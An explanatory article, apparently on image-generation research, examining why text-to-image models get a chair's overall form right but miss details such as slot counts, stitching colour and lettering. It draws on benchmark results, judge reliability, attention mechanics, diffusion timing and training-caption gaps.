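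Across all categories, Nano Banana Pro passed at most 88 per cent of the hard checks and 97 per cent of the easy ones. If its errors were independent, about one image in five would pass all twenty checks. The chair also has twenty checks, but it is probably easier than most of these prompts, many of which are hundreds of words long.

The open models scored far lower. Their attribute scores of about 1 mean that, on at least nine images in ten, they got five or more of the ten hard questions wrong. They scored 48 and 49 on the easy questions, so they could usually get the basic colours and shapes right but not the finer ones.

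*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, tested 18 models, including a later OpenAI model. It used 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. The judge considers 56 aspects of an image, skips those that don't apply, and scores each of the others 0 (fail), 60 (pass) or 100 (excellent).

With the Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 came first with 64.7, followed by Nano Banana 2 with 59.8, GPT Image 1.5 with 59.7 and Nano Banana Pro with 59.5. A model that passed every item without excelling at any would score 60, so these scores are not percentages of requirements met either. For a single aspect, a score of *S* means the pass rate was between *S* and *S* / 0.6 per cent.

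GPT Image 2 scored above 90 for graphic design, so it passed more than 90 per cent of the time. The best score for material properties was 84, which is a good sign for the chair's beech, brass and matt finish. Models did worst on physical and biological structure. None scored above 42 for realistic object structure, and a score of 42 means a pass rate between 42 and 70 per cent. The best score for human anatomy was 21, which means a pass rate between 21 and 35 per cent.

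Quantity and two-dimensional position were in the middle, averaging between 40 and 60 across the 18 models. Those averages include some weak models, so the leaders may do considerably better, as Gemini-3-Pro-Image did on the plain counting templates in *LogicVal*. The models differed most in text accuracy. A handful scored above 60, while the weaker ones often scored below 35.

None of these benchmarks includes GPT Image 2.5 or OpenAI's current Images 2.6, so they cannot show how much the newest releases have improved.

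### Which older failures are mostly gone?

Image generators have improved most clearly at spelling short text. Stable Diffusion XL got none of the three-token texts right in the tests by Hayes and colleagues. Nano Banana Pro scored 95 on the easy text questions in *BizGenEval*, so its pass rate could be as high as 97.5 per cent. Those questions covered documents with much more lettering than a chair. A good current model should be able to spell MILO, though it might still put the word in the wrong place.

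Current models also have much less trouble with simple combinations of colours and objects. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses prompts such as a blue carrot or a toothbrush below a pizza. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for checking and correcting images during generation, reports a score of 90 per cent on GenEval but treats the result as secondary because so many systems now score highly.

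High GenEval scores don't carry over to detailed design work. Li, Zeng and colleagues point out that the first version of Qwen-Image scored 0.87 out of 1 on GenEval, slightly above GPT-Image-1.0 at 0.84. On the hard questions in *BizGenEval*, Qwen-Image scored 2.8 out of 100 and GPT-Image-1.0 scored 11.2. A designer can therefore learn very little from a GenEval score alone about whether a model can handle a specification.

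Designs with a lot of text remain difficult. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) contains 49 tasks built from professional design templates. In one, models had to create a complete layout from a description that included all the required wording. Text-reading software recognised the intended wording 75 per cent of the time with GPT-Image-1.5 and 73 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana 2). The software may have misread some decorative lettering, so the true rates could be higher, but a poster with six or seven pieces of text would still often contain an error.

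### Can automatic judges see small details?

Benchmark scores depend on judges that also make mistakes. Li, Zeng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and compared its answers with those of people who had experience in visual design or data interpretation. The two agreed 90.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison appears to rest on about 500 answers, from 50 people who each judged ten questions.

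This is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to decide whether an individual image meets the specification. If a judge had a 91 per cent chance of being right about each of the chair's ten requirements, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right for only 39 per cent of images. A manufacturer using it as the final check would reject many good pictures or approve a chair with a sixth slot.

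Older open judges did worse. Hayes and colleagues' system agreed with people on 67.4 per cent of images. VQAScore, which scores how well an image fits its prompt, agreed on 57.7 per cent when its scores were converted to pass or fail, and on less than 30 per cent for lettering. Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance from their own judge on counting and long text, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had marked every image in those two categories of the main results as a failure. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with them every time.

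Newer vision-language models also have trouble counting. Deganutti and colleagues asked four of them how many elements a design contained. The best, GPT-5.4, was off by an average of 5.8 on designs that typically had about 12. Five slots on a plain grey background are much easier to count than overlapping layers of text and decoration, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of detail that matters before relying on it.

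Du and colleagues found that judges often miss very small misalignments, such as a slight gap along the edge of a frame, and recommend measuring these directly from the pixels. They also warn that grading the same image again can give a different score. In a separate batch, their system without learned skills averaged 69 per cent completeness, below the 75 to 82 per cent implied by their other results. The system produced different designs in each run, which could explain part of the shortfall.

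A judge that ranks models well may still be poor at judging individual images. Li, Hu and colleagues trained their own judge on more than 130,000 images that professionals had marked. Its ranking of the 18 models correlated at 0.92 with human experts' ranking, but this is weak evidence that it judged a particular button or slot correctly. It also missed some large differences between models. The experts gave Nano Banana Pro 8.6 out of 10 and GPT Image 1.5 only 7.4, but the judge scored them almost equally.

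A model may also be biased when it judges images from its own company's generators. Gemini 3 Flash ranked two Google models highest on *BizGenEval*, and Li, Zeng and colleagues give only an overall agreement figure, which could hide some bias. Alibaba's judge does not obviously favour Alibaba. It ranked Qwen-Image-2512 twelfth, while the human experts ranked it eighth.

As a safeguard, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a second judge from another developer answer the same questions. It also measures how much scores change with the random starting noise. With one image per prompt, scores typically varied by 1.3 points for one model and 2.4 for another, so a lead of a point or two may be luck. Averaging four images per prompt cut this variation by about half.

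### Why preference votes are a poor substitute

Some rankings use preference votes instead of checklists. People choose which of two images they like better, or software trained on such choices predicts which they would pick. This is useful for measuring appeal, but someone comparing two chairs may choose the more attractive one without counting its slots. Even if voters judged only accuracy, a vote would show which image was closer to the specification, not whether either was close enough. A model could win 70 per cent of its comparisons and still get the lettering wrong every time.

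Deganutti and colleagues found a case where preference scores favored the less accurate model. They had two models adapt 13 finished layouts to a new shape, and people checked whether all the main elements had survived. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image kept them in all 13 layouts and GPT-Image-1.5 in only three. GPT-Image-1.5 did preserve the wording in every layout, while Gemini made a mistake in one, but that hardly makes up for losing a main element such as a product photo. Yet three automatic scores based on human preferences, PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward, all rated GPT-Image-1.5 higher.

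## Why does the overall form survive when the details do not?

An image generator has many chances to get the overall form of a chair right. The words "legs", "seat" and "backrest" all indicate a chair, the chair fills much of the frame, and its outline appears early in the process, when the prompt has the most influence. A detail such as a brass button depends on two or three words and a few dozen pixels. A model can lose it while encoding the prompt, matching words to places in the image, removing noise, or working on a compressed picture. Researchers have tested several of these explanations, almost entirely on open models, by altering a model's internal workings and checking how its images change. The results therefore apply less directly to commercial systems.

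### What the text encoder keeps

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, open models from 2022 and 2023, use text encoders from the CLIP family, which developers train to match pictures with captions. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the prompt. The chair's ten requirements take about 45 words, or roughly 60 tokens with punctuation, so they would fit. If the designer opened with another 25 words about the lighting and camera angle, the matt finish and the grey background might be cut from the end of the prompt.

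CLIP is also weak on word order. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) gave it pictures with two captions that differed only in word order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP picked the right caption only somewhat more often than chance. This is probably because it was trained to match captions with pictures among thousands of unrelated ones, which it could usually do by registering only which things a caption mentions. For the chair, that would not distinguish "teal seat, orange stitching" from "orange seat, teal stitching".

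The encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so its numbers for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. In "orange stitching on the seat edge only", the numbers for "stitching" are the same with or without "only". The restriction can affect the image only through the numbers for "only", any later words and the end marker, which summarises the whole prompt.

That summary strongly affects the overall form. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, swapped the end markers within 1,000 pairs of prompts before Stable Diffusion 1.5 made the pictures. When the words came from "a blue bird" and the end marker from "a brown chair", the picture tended to show a chair, although some information from the other words still came through. Petrov, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *ShapeWords*, similarly found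 that to control an object's shape in Stable Diffusion 2.1 they needed to change the end marker as well as the object's name. A single summary can therefore be enough to get the kind of object right, but it has much less room for details such as a button, its material and its position.

Newer systems add encoders that process language better, or replace the old ones with them. *eDiff-I* (Balaji, Nah and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with T5, a language model trained only on text, in the same NVIDIA image generator. With CLIP alone, the pictures had the right overall look but tended to miss fine details. With T5 alone, they showed individual objects better, but the overall look was less accurate. Using both encoders together worked best.

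Some later developers kept both CLIP and T5. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025). FLUX.1 uses T5 to represent the prompt's separate tokens and CLIP only for an overall summary, according to *FullFlow* (2026). Others, including the developers of Qwen-Image and MOSS-Image, now use a full language model as the encoder.

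A better encoder can also change how the generator extracts a requirement from the prompt. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models to draw two objects in a stated arrangement. When each word had a random code, one part of the model read the spatial relation and another read the objects' attributes. With T5, the model read both from a single token, because T5 had already combined them. The experiment shows how a phrase like "left of" affects the picture, but it doesn't explain why larger models get the arrangement wrong, since both kinds of small model learned the task almost perfectly.

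### How teal gets onto the stitching

The generator has to match the encoded words to parts of the picture. It does this with attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each patch of the image has a query, a list of *d* numbers that forms one row of *Q*. Each token in the prompt has a key, a row of *K*, and a value, a row of *V* that holds the content the token can pass on. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of patch and token, and dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function then turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted average of all the values.

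The formula does not reserve a colour for one object. Suppose that a patch on the edge of the seat, where the stitching belongs, has a score of 2.0 for "orange" and 1.5 for "teal". Of the weight shared by those two words, 62 per cent goes to orange and 38 per cent to teal, so the patch receives a mixture. The scores could plausibly be this close because the patch covers both seat and stitching. Image patches also exchange information with their neighbours, so teal can spread to the thread from the patches around it. Researchers call this spread of one object's colour to another attribute leakage.

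The button is instead at risk of neglect. If "button" scores 1 at the patch where it belongs, and "shell", "slots" and "backrest" each score 3, the button gets about 4 per cent of the weight. If its share is no larger at any other patch, the picture may have no button.

Chefer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion in *Attend-and-Excite*. For each object in the prompt, their method finds the patch that gives the object's word the most attention. It then adjusts the latent to raise the lowest of these maximums before denoising continues. Objects that had been missing appeared more often, which is good evidence that neglect was one of the causes. The method is hard to transfer to newer models because their attention works differently.

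Most leading models now put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, according to *TIDE* (2026). In the older design, a patch divided its attention among the words in one layer and among the other patches in another. In the joint design, it divides a single total among words and patches together. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that FLUX.1 uses 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture. If every score were equal, the text would get about 11 per cent of the attention. The chair's prompt would fill only a small part of the 512 text places, and the rest would be padding.

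To test whether this dilution does any harm, Lv and colleagues multiplied the scores between patches and words by a factor γ greater than 1. If *s*<sub>ik</sub> is the score between patch *i* and token *k*, the weight that the patch gives to word *j* becomes:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{text}}e^{\gamma s_{ik}}+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{image}}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

They applied the factor only in the early steps. On the benchmark T2I-CompBench, the score for spatial relations rose by 16 per cent for FLUX.1-dev and 28 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, relative to the unmodified models. The score for shape rose by only 6 and 3 per cent. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on images with improved captions to suppress artefacts, so the gains cannot be attributed to the factor alone. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that weak attention to the text causes errors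 in modern open models. The evidence is stronger for spatial relations, such as the position of the button, than for shape, such as the taper of the legs.

The prompt also seems to have most of its effect in the first layers of the network. *TexTailor* (2026) reports tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on 633 prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations. Cutting off the text in individual blocks of layers, especially the first 20 or so, damaged the images more than removing blocks altogether.

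*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Some models wrap the prompt in fixed formatting tokens that don't describe the picture. Blocking and swapping parts of the attention showed that image patches take in the meaning of the prompt in the first layer, and the formatting tokens then pick up the identity of the objects from the patches. Deeper layers rely mainly on this stored identity and much less on the original words. This would help a chair remain a chair throughout the network. The experiments tested object identity, so they don't show whether the tokens also store details such as the colour of the chair's stitching.

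### Outline first, stitching later

A diffusion model learns to denoise from training pictures with added noise. At noise level *t*, the noisy picture is

$$x_t=a_t x_0+s_t\varepsilon$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the clean picture, ε is random noise, *a*<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the picture remains and *s*<sub>t</sub> sets how much noise there is. As the noise level rises, *a*<sub>t</sub> falls and *s*<sub>t</sub> grows.

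Most of the power in a natural image is in its broad shapes, and fine structures such as wood grain and thread have much less. Random noise has equal power at every scale, so it hides the fine structures first. If the noise has a power of 1 at each scale, a part of the picture with power *P* stands out only while *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>*P* is greater than *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Suppose the chair's outline has a power of 100 and its stitching a power of 1, and that *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> = 1, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The noise becomes stronger than the stitching when *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> falls below 0.5, but it doesn't become stronger than the outline until *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> falls below about 0.01. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise, so the model can settle the outline long before the stitching.

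Measurements fit this account. When Yi and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 steps, the attention maps for individual words had recognisable shapes after about ten steps. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, the main objects and their layout stabilised within roughly the first 30 per cent of the process, when high-resolution details were still absent.

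The influence of the prompt also fades. Balaji and colleagues demonstrated this by switching from one prompt to another partway through generation:

| Share of steps, at the end, that used the second prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| 7% | No visible change |
| 30% | Influences from both prompts, with a lion and honey in place of a lemur and cards |
| 60% | The second prompt overrode the first |

This is a single illustrated example from a 2022 model, but it is a direct intervention. A new prompt could still replace the animal and what it held when only 30 per cent of the steps remained, so the prompt keeps its influence for longer than "layout is decided early" might suggest.

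In later experiments, the prompt also made little difference near the end of the process. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), the researchers added a little noise to a finished picture and had Stable Diffusion 2.0 remove it, using either the right prompt or a wrong one. The results were nearly identical. They saw signs of the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

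Image generators may lose details because they learn to rely less on the caption once most of the noise is gone. By that stage, a training picture of a chair with orange stitching already shows the orange, so the model can predict the remaining noise without the caption. If the thread has started to turn teal by the same stage of generation, the model treats the teal as part of the picture and sharpens it. This is an inference from the training method, but it fits the attention maps that Balaji and colleagues published, where attention to the text is strong at high noise and weak at low noise.

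Some small details form while the prompt still has influence. *SuperEdit* (2025) introduced an editing instruction at different points in the process. Changing the background to sky worked best in steps 0 to 10, while turning a teddy bear red worked best in steps 10 to 20. When the colour instruction came earlier or later, the change was inconsistent or incomplete.

Lettering can also be changed fairly late in generation. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changed the words in images by altering a few attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and DeepFloyd IF. The wording was more accurate, and the rest of the image changed less, when the intervention began after the first steps had fixed the overall structure.

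The order is also not the same for every feature inside a network. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that at one layer, features related to colour were most active in the first steps and features related to geometry in the later ones. This doesn't quite match the timing in *SuperEdit*, but *DifFRACT* measured activity inside a layer, while *SuperEdit* measured the success of an edit.

The chair's details may therefore fail at different times. The five slots form broad stripes across the backrest, so the model probably sets their number along with the layout. If the layout has six, the later steps will produce six well-finished slots. The thread is much finer and appears later, when the prompt has less influence over its colour. None of these experiments tested counting directly, so the explanation for the slots is only plausible.

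In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 100 million images with captions in a fixed format under headings. With prompts in that format, attention from image patches to the text was strong at first and weaker later. With free-form prompts, attention to the text lacked this strong start, and the images left out objects or distorted spatial relations. The researchers then added gates that scale the output of attention. A standard gate depends on the content of the image and text, while their new gate also depends on how far denoising has progressed.

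| Model | Free-form prompts (DPG-Bench, out of 100) | Prompts rewritten in the training format |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Standard gate | 59.0 | 78.3 |
| Gate that depends on the step | 60.7 | 79.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models need strong attention to the text in the early steps, but their results only partly support this. They report that the standard gate weakened early attention to the text, yet the model with that gate still beat the one with no gate on free-form prompts. Something else must have helped, perhaps that the gate also kept formatting tokens from absorbing so much attention. The format of the prompt mattered far more than either gate. The models had only about 1.2 billion parameters and made images 320 pixels wide, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current products.

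### What guidance can and can't fix

Most open diffusion models have a setting that strengthens the prompt, called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt *C* and once with an empty prompt ∅, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+w\left[\varepsilon(x_t,C)-\varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

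The guidance scale *w* sets how strongly the prompt influences the result. At *w* = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The older open models typically use a scale between 5 and 7.5.

Guidance makes the requested objects and style more prominent, but the second prediction it requires roughly doubles the computation. If *w* is too high, colours become oversaturated, contrast becomes harsh and different random starts produce more similar pictures. A designer who turns guidance up to get a stronger teal may lose the matt finish.

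It also works poorly for fine details because it can only enlarge a difference the model has already predicted. If the model makes nearly the same prediction for "five slots" as for "six slots", multiplying the difference by 7 won't produce the right number of slots. Late in the process, there is little difference left to enlarge. When Yi and colleagues removed the prompt from the later steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images hardly changed and the computation fell by more than a quarter.

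### Stitches smaller than a token

Many models work on a latent, a version of the image shrunk eightfold in each direction. A stitch 20 pixels long spans only 2.5 cells of the latent. FLUX.1 also groups the cells two by two into tokens, so a picture 1,024 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 tokens. Each token covers 16 pixels in each direction, so the stitch is 1.25 tokens long and, at perhaps four pixels wide, a quarter of a token across.

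The stitch can still survive, because each cell holds several numbers that can describe what is inside it. An 8-by-8-pixel area in full colour contains 192 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL reduce these to four per cell, a 48-fold compression, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 keep 16, a 12-fold compression. Stability AI's researchers found that the extra numbers made the decoded pictures more faithful to the originals, and the benefit is easiest to see in small lettering, distant faces and thin lines.

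A developer can separate the decoder's mistakes from the generator's by compressing a real photograph of a chair with orange stitching and decoding it again, without generating anything. If the thread comes back blurred or broken, a better prompt won't help. If it comes back intact, the decoder can reproduce such a thread, so a teal one in a generated picture probably has another cause.

Compression is a good explanation for ragged thread or a misshapen letter in MILO, especially in older models. It doesn't explain a sixth slot well, because if the slots are 40 pixels apart, each has five latent cells to itself, which is plenty for a decoder to keep them separate. It also can't explain why the button is on the wrong side.

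### What long prompts reveal

Jiao and colleagues built DetailMaster to measure these losses with prompts closer to a professional specification. They started with detailed captions of real photographs, averaging 68 tokens, and had language models add more details about each photograph. The 4,116 resulting prompts average 285 tokens, so a CLIP encoder would cut off nearly three quarters of a typical one.

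The benchmark checks four kinds of requirement. Character attributes are the properties of the main objects, animals and people, and character locations are their positions in the frame. Scene attributes cover the background, lighting and style, while entity relationships cover how things are arranged or interact. Each prompt has about 18 checks, close to the 20 that the chair's ten requirements break down into. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores the images, and an object counts as present only if both that model and a separate object detector detect it.

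The table gives the percentage of checks passed by some of the models.

| Model | Text encoder | Object attributes | Locations | Relationships | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 24 | 11 | 10 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 49 | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5, with a CLIP summary | 51 | 42 | 47 | 96 |
| SANA | Gemma 2, a language model | 41 | 23 | 30 | 90 |
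| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 51 | 47 | 60 | 98 |
| GPT Image-1 | Not published | 59 | 54 | 63 | 98 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Not published | 58 | 46 | 62 | 99 |

The newer models almost always got the background right but put things in the right place only about half the time. Part of this gap comes from the method, since a judge can more easily approve a broad description of a background than an exact position. A more lenient judge, InternVL3-9B, raised GPT Image-1's score from 54 to 70 per cent for locations and from 63 to 83 per cent for relationships. The ranking of the models barely changed, and backgrounds still scored much higher, at over 99 per cent.

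Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, was the newest model in the test but scored below GPT Image-1 on most details. Jiao and colleagues noticed that it tended to zoom out, which made the main objects smaller. When a prompt asked for several identical objects, it often drew too many and spread the requested features among them, so no single object had them all.

Jiao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to attributes leaking between objects, but in their results missing objects seem to have been a much bigger problem. GPT Image-1 got 59 per cent of all object attributes right, and 92 per cent of those belonging to objects that the judges found. So about 35 per cent of the attributes belonged to objects that the judges did not find, and only about 5 per cent were wrong on objects that they did. Some of the "missing" objects may have been there but too small or too badly drawn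 to recognise. A minor object in a crowded scene is itself a detail, like the chair's button.

Accuracy also fell as prompts got longer in every model in that analysis. Even the objects that did appear had more wrong attributes. Length may not be the cause, because a longer prompt usually describes a more complicated picture. A cleaner test would describe the same picture in a short prompt and a long one.

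The scores are also weak evidence about how much the encoder matters. Qwen-Image uses a language model as its encoder and scores well, but SANA uses one too and scores lower than FLUX.1-dev, which relies mainly on the older T5. These models also differ in size, training data and design, so the encoder's effect on the scores can't be isolated from the table.

For a controlled comparison, Jiao and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion XL by adding T5 to its CLIP encoders. They trained four versions on 2 million images, varying the maximum prompt length and the length of the training captions. The short captions had at most 30 tokens.

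| Token limit | Training captions | Object attributes | Locations | Relationships | Background | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Short | 24.4 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 29.3 | 46.6 |
| 512 | Short | 25.4 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 34.8 | 66.2 |
| 77 | Long | 27.4 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 33.7 | 53.7 |
| 512 | Long | 30.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

Jiao and colleagues found that long captions with the small limit beat short captions with the large one for objects, locations and relationships, though sometimes by less than a point. They say long captions won "consistently", but the larger limit helped more for background and style. This may be because descriptions of the whole scene often come near the end of a prompt, where a 77-token limit would remove them.

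Training on long captions also helped with short prompts. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts average 13 tokens, it raised the colour score from 0.57 to 0.61 with the 77-token limit. Those prompts fit easily within the limit, so the model must have learned something about attaching colours to objects. The way developers write captions, including what they leave out, is therefore a cause of lost details separate from the token limit.

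Even with both changes, the model remained far behind newer ones, scoring 12.5 per cent for locations against 42 per cent for FLUX.1-dev. The researchers trained only a small connector between T5 and the image generator and left the rest of Stable Diffusion XL as it was. The experiment therefore shows that prompt length and captions matter but explain only a small part of the progress since 2023.

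### Models that don't remove noise

The order in which diffusion removes noise cannot be the only reason that details are lost, because some image generators with no denoising steps show the same pattern. Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model that generates image tokens one after another, passed 92 per cent of DetailMaster's background checks but only 27 per cent of its location checks.

A model that draws the chair row by row from the top has to place all five slots when it reaches the first row that crosses them, before it has drawn any slot in full. Later rows will tend to continue whatever that row started. This is a plausible source of counting errors, but the experiments on diffusion models do not test it.

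These findings also reveal little about the leading commercial products. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the weights of its best image models, so outsiders cannot swap an end marker, boost the attention to one word or test the decoder by itself. The companies also withhold much of the information that would help explain failures, including their training captions and how far they compress an image. An outside researcher can show that GPT Image-1 put an object in the wrong place, but not which part of the system caused the error.

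## Why does the model draw something more typical than what was asked?

A text-to-image model learns what words mean from captioned pictures, and most captions leave out the details that matter to a designer. When a prompt describes something that captions rarely mention, the model tends to draw what pictures of that subject usually show. For example, many models still draw a clock at ten past ten whatever time the prompt gives. The best models of 2026 can draw the requested time. However, instructions about what to leave out often fail in the models that researchers have tested.

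### What captions leave out

Someone selling a chair online might caption the photo "solid beech dining chair". They are unlikely to add that the back has five slots or that there are no armrests, because buyers can see that. Training on the photo and its caption can teach a model to draw slots, but not to connect their number to the word "five".

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025), a survey of research on negation, counting and spatial relations, collects figures on these gaps in training data. About 0.6 per cent of the captions in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures from the web, contain an explicit negation such as "no" or "without". Scenes with more than five objects make up under 2 per cent of training samples, and complex arrangements with several spatial relations under 5 per cent.

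Explicit negation appears in 0.6 per cent of the 400 million captions, or 2.4 million, so the survey's abstract overstates the case when it describes a "near-total absence". But many of those captions probably teach a model very little, because a phrase like "not for sale" doesn't describe what the picture shows.

Captions with usable counts are even rarer. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) found roughly 200,000 suitable pictures in LAION-400M, or one in 2,000, according to *CountCLIP* (2024), which replicated the study. The caption had to contain a number from "two" to "ten", and software had to detect the same number of objects in the picture. When the 2023 study used captions with a stated number to search for pictures, the original CLIP mostly matched the kind of object and ignored the number.

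Crowded scenes may be a bigger problem than rare words. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 draws the requested number of objects more accurately when that number appears more often in web captions. To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained small diffusion models on up to 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. Some training sets contained every number equally often, while others contained mostly low numbers, as web captions do. With little training data, crowded scenes reduced accuracy more than this imbalance did, especially for counting. The models learned each concept reliably once they had enough data.

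The models had more trouble with new combinations. The researchers withheld certain pairs, such as a particular colour with a particular count, and the more pairs they withheld, the less accurate the models were on unseen pairs. So a model that has seen many teal seats and plenty of orange thread could still struggle to draw a teal seat with orange thread.

### Long captions written by machines

OpenAI addressed the caption gap in DALL-E 3 (2023) by having a captioning model write detailed descriptions of the training pictures. Vatsa and colleagues cite this as an attempt to get precise numbers into the training data. Jiao and colleagues showed with Stable Diffusion XL that longer captions help. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) reports average gains of more than 24 per cent after fine-tuning models on synthetic data about the states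 of objects.

DALL-E 3 still had trouble with counts and absences. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other commercial systems on prompts for 1 to 100 objects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, none of the five reached 0.75, even for prompts with 25 objects or fewer. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that included DALL-E 3. In that study, negation prompts failed most often, and no model got more than 50 per cent agreement from human judges.

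Better captions would still leave these gaps. A captioning model describes what is in the picture, so it is no more likely than a human seller to mention missing armrests. It also has to count correctly, which vision-language models often fail to do. Even accurate captions cover only a small share of the possible combinations, as Jeong and colleagues point out.

### Why the typical version is the safer prediction

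During training, the text is a caption for a picture that already exists, but a designer's prompt is an instruction to make a new one. This difference matters when the request is unusual.

Suppose ordinary glasses of wine outnumber glasses filled to the brim by 1,000 to 1 in the training pictures. Suppose also that the words "full glass of wine" are 100 times as likely to accompany a brimming glass as an ordinary one. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a picture with this caption shows a brimming glass:

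$$\frac{P(\text{brim}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{brim})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{P(\text{brim})}{P(\text{ordinary})}=100\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{10}$$

A model that learned these invented frequencies perfectly would fill the glass to the brim about once in eleven tries. The word "full" would make that result much more likely, but not enough to outweigh the greater number of ordinary glasses.

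*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) calls this pull toward the typical "prior lock-in". It tests models on ordinary prompts and on prompts that contradict everyday knowledge. Models that did well on the ordinary prompts, such as Qwen-Image, did not always do proportionally better on the others. The paper suggests that stronger learned associations make it harder for a model to follow prompts that contradict them, but this is an interpretation, because the models also differ in many other ways.

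Later training doesn't necessarily remove these biases. *CSF* (2026) found that biases from the original training remained in fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, and used them to work out which base model a version came from.

### Thirty kinds of architecture

*Architecture inside the mirage* (Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues, 2026) tested Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney on 30 prompts in January 2025. Twenty prompts named a style of building, such as Byzantine or Art Deco, and ten named a motif, such as a mansard roof. Each generator had four attempts at each prompt, and four of the 600 attempts produced no image. Two architectural historians marked every image accurate or inaccurate against written criteria and settled disagreements by discussion.

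On average, 42 per cent of the images were accurate. Imagen 3 did best at 52 per cent and Microsoft's generator worst at 32 per cent, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

Common styles averaged 2.05 accurate images out of four, and rare ones 0.76. This fits a pull towards the typical, but the evidence is thin. The comparison used only 15 common and five rare prompts, and its p-value was 0.049. "Rare" also describes a term's place in architectural history, not how often it appears in training data. Several of the rare prompts were for exact motifs, such as a Greek key pattern, which may be harder to draw than a building in a general style.

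When asked for a Doric or Ionic capital (the carved top of a column), the generators drew one that looked Corinthian about 60 per cent of the time. A Doric capital is plain, an Ionic one has scrolls, and a Corinthian one is covered in leaves. With 20 images of each type, about two of the 40 Doric and Ionic images were correct (5 per cent), compared with 19 of the 20 Corinthian ones (95 per cent).

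Magrill and colleagues attribute this to over-embellishment, which they also saw in extra windows, arches and carvings. A generator that puts leaves on almost every capital will get the Corinthian ones right without distinguishing between the three types. Rarity is a poor explanation here, because all three are famous. The researchers also suggest that the training captions may not have distinguished between similar-looking forms.

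The errors were also consistent. Of the 150 sets of four images, 31 per cent had all four right and 42 per cent had all four wrong. If each image had an independent 42 per cent chance of being accurate, those figures would be about 3 and 11 per cent. Success therefore depended much more on the prompt and the generator than on the random start.

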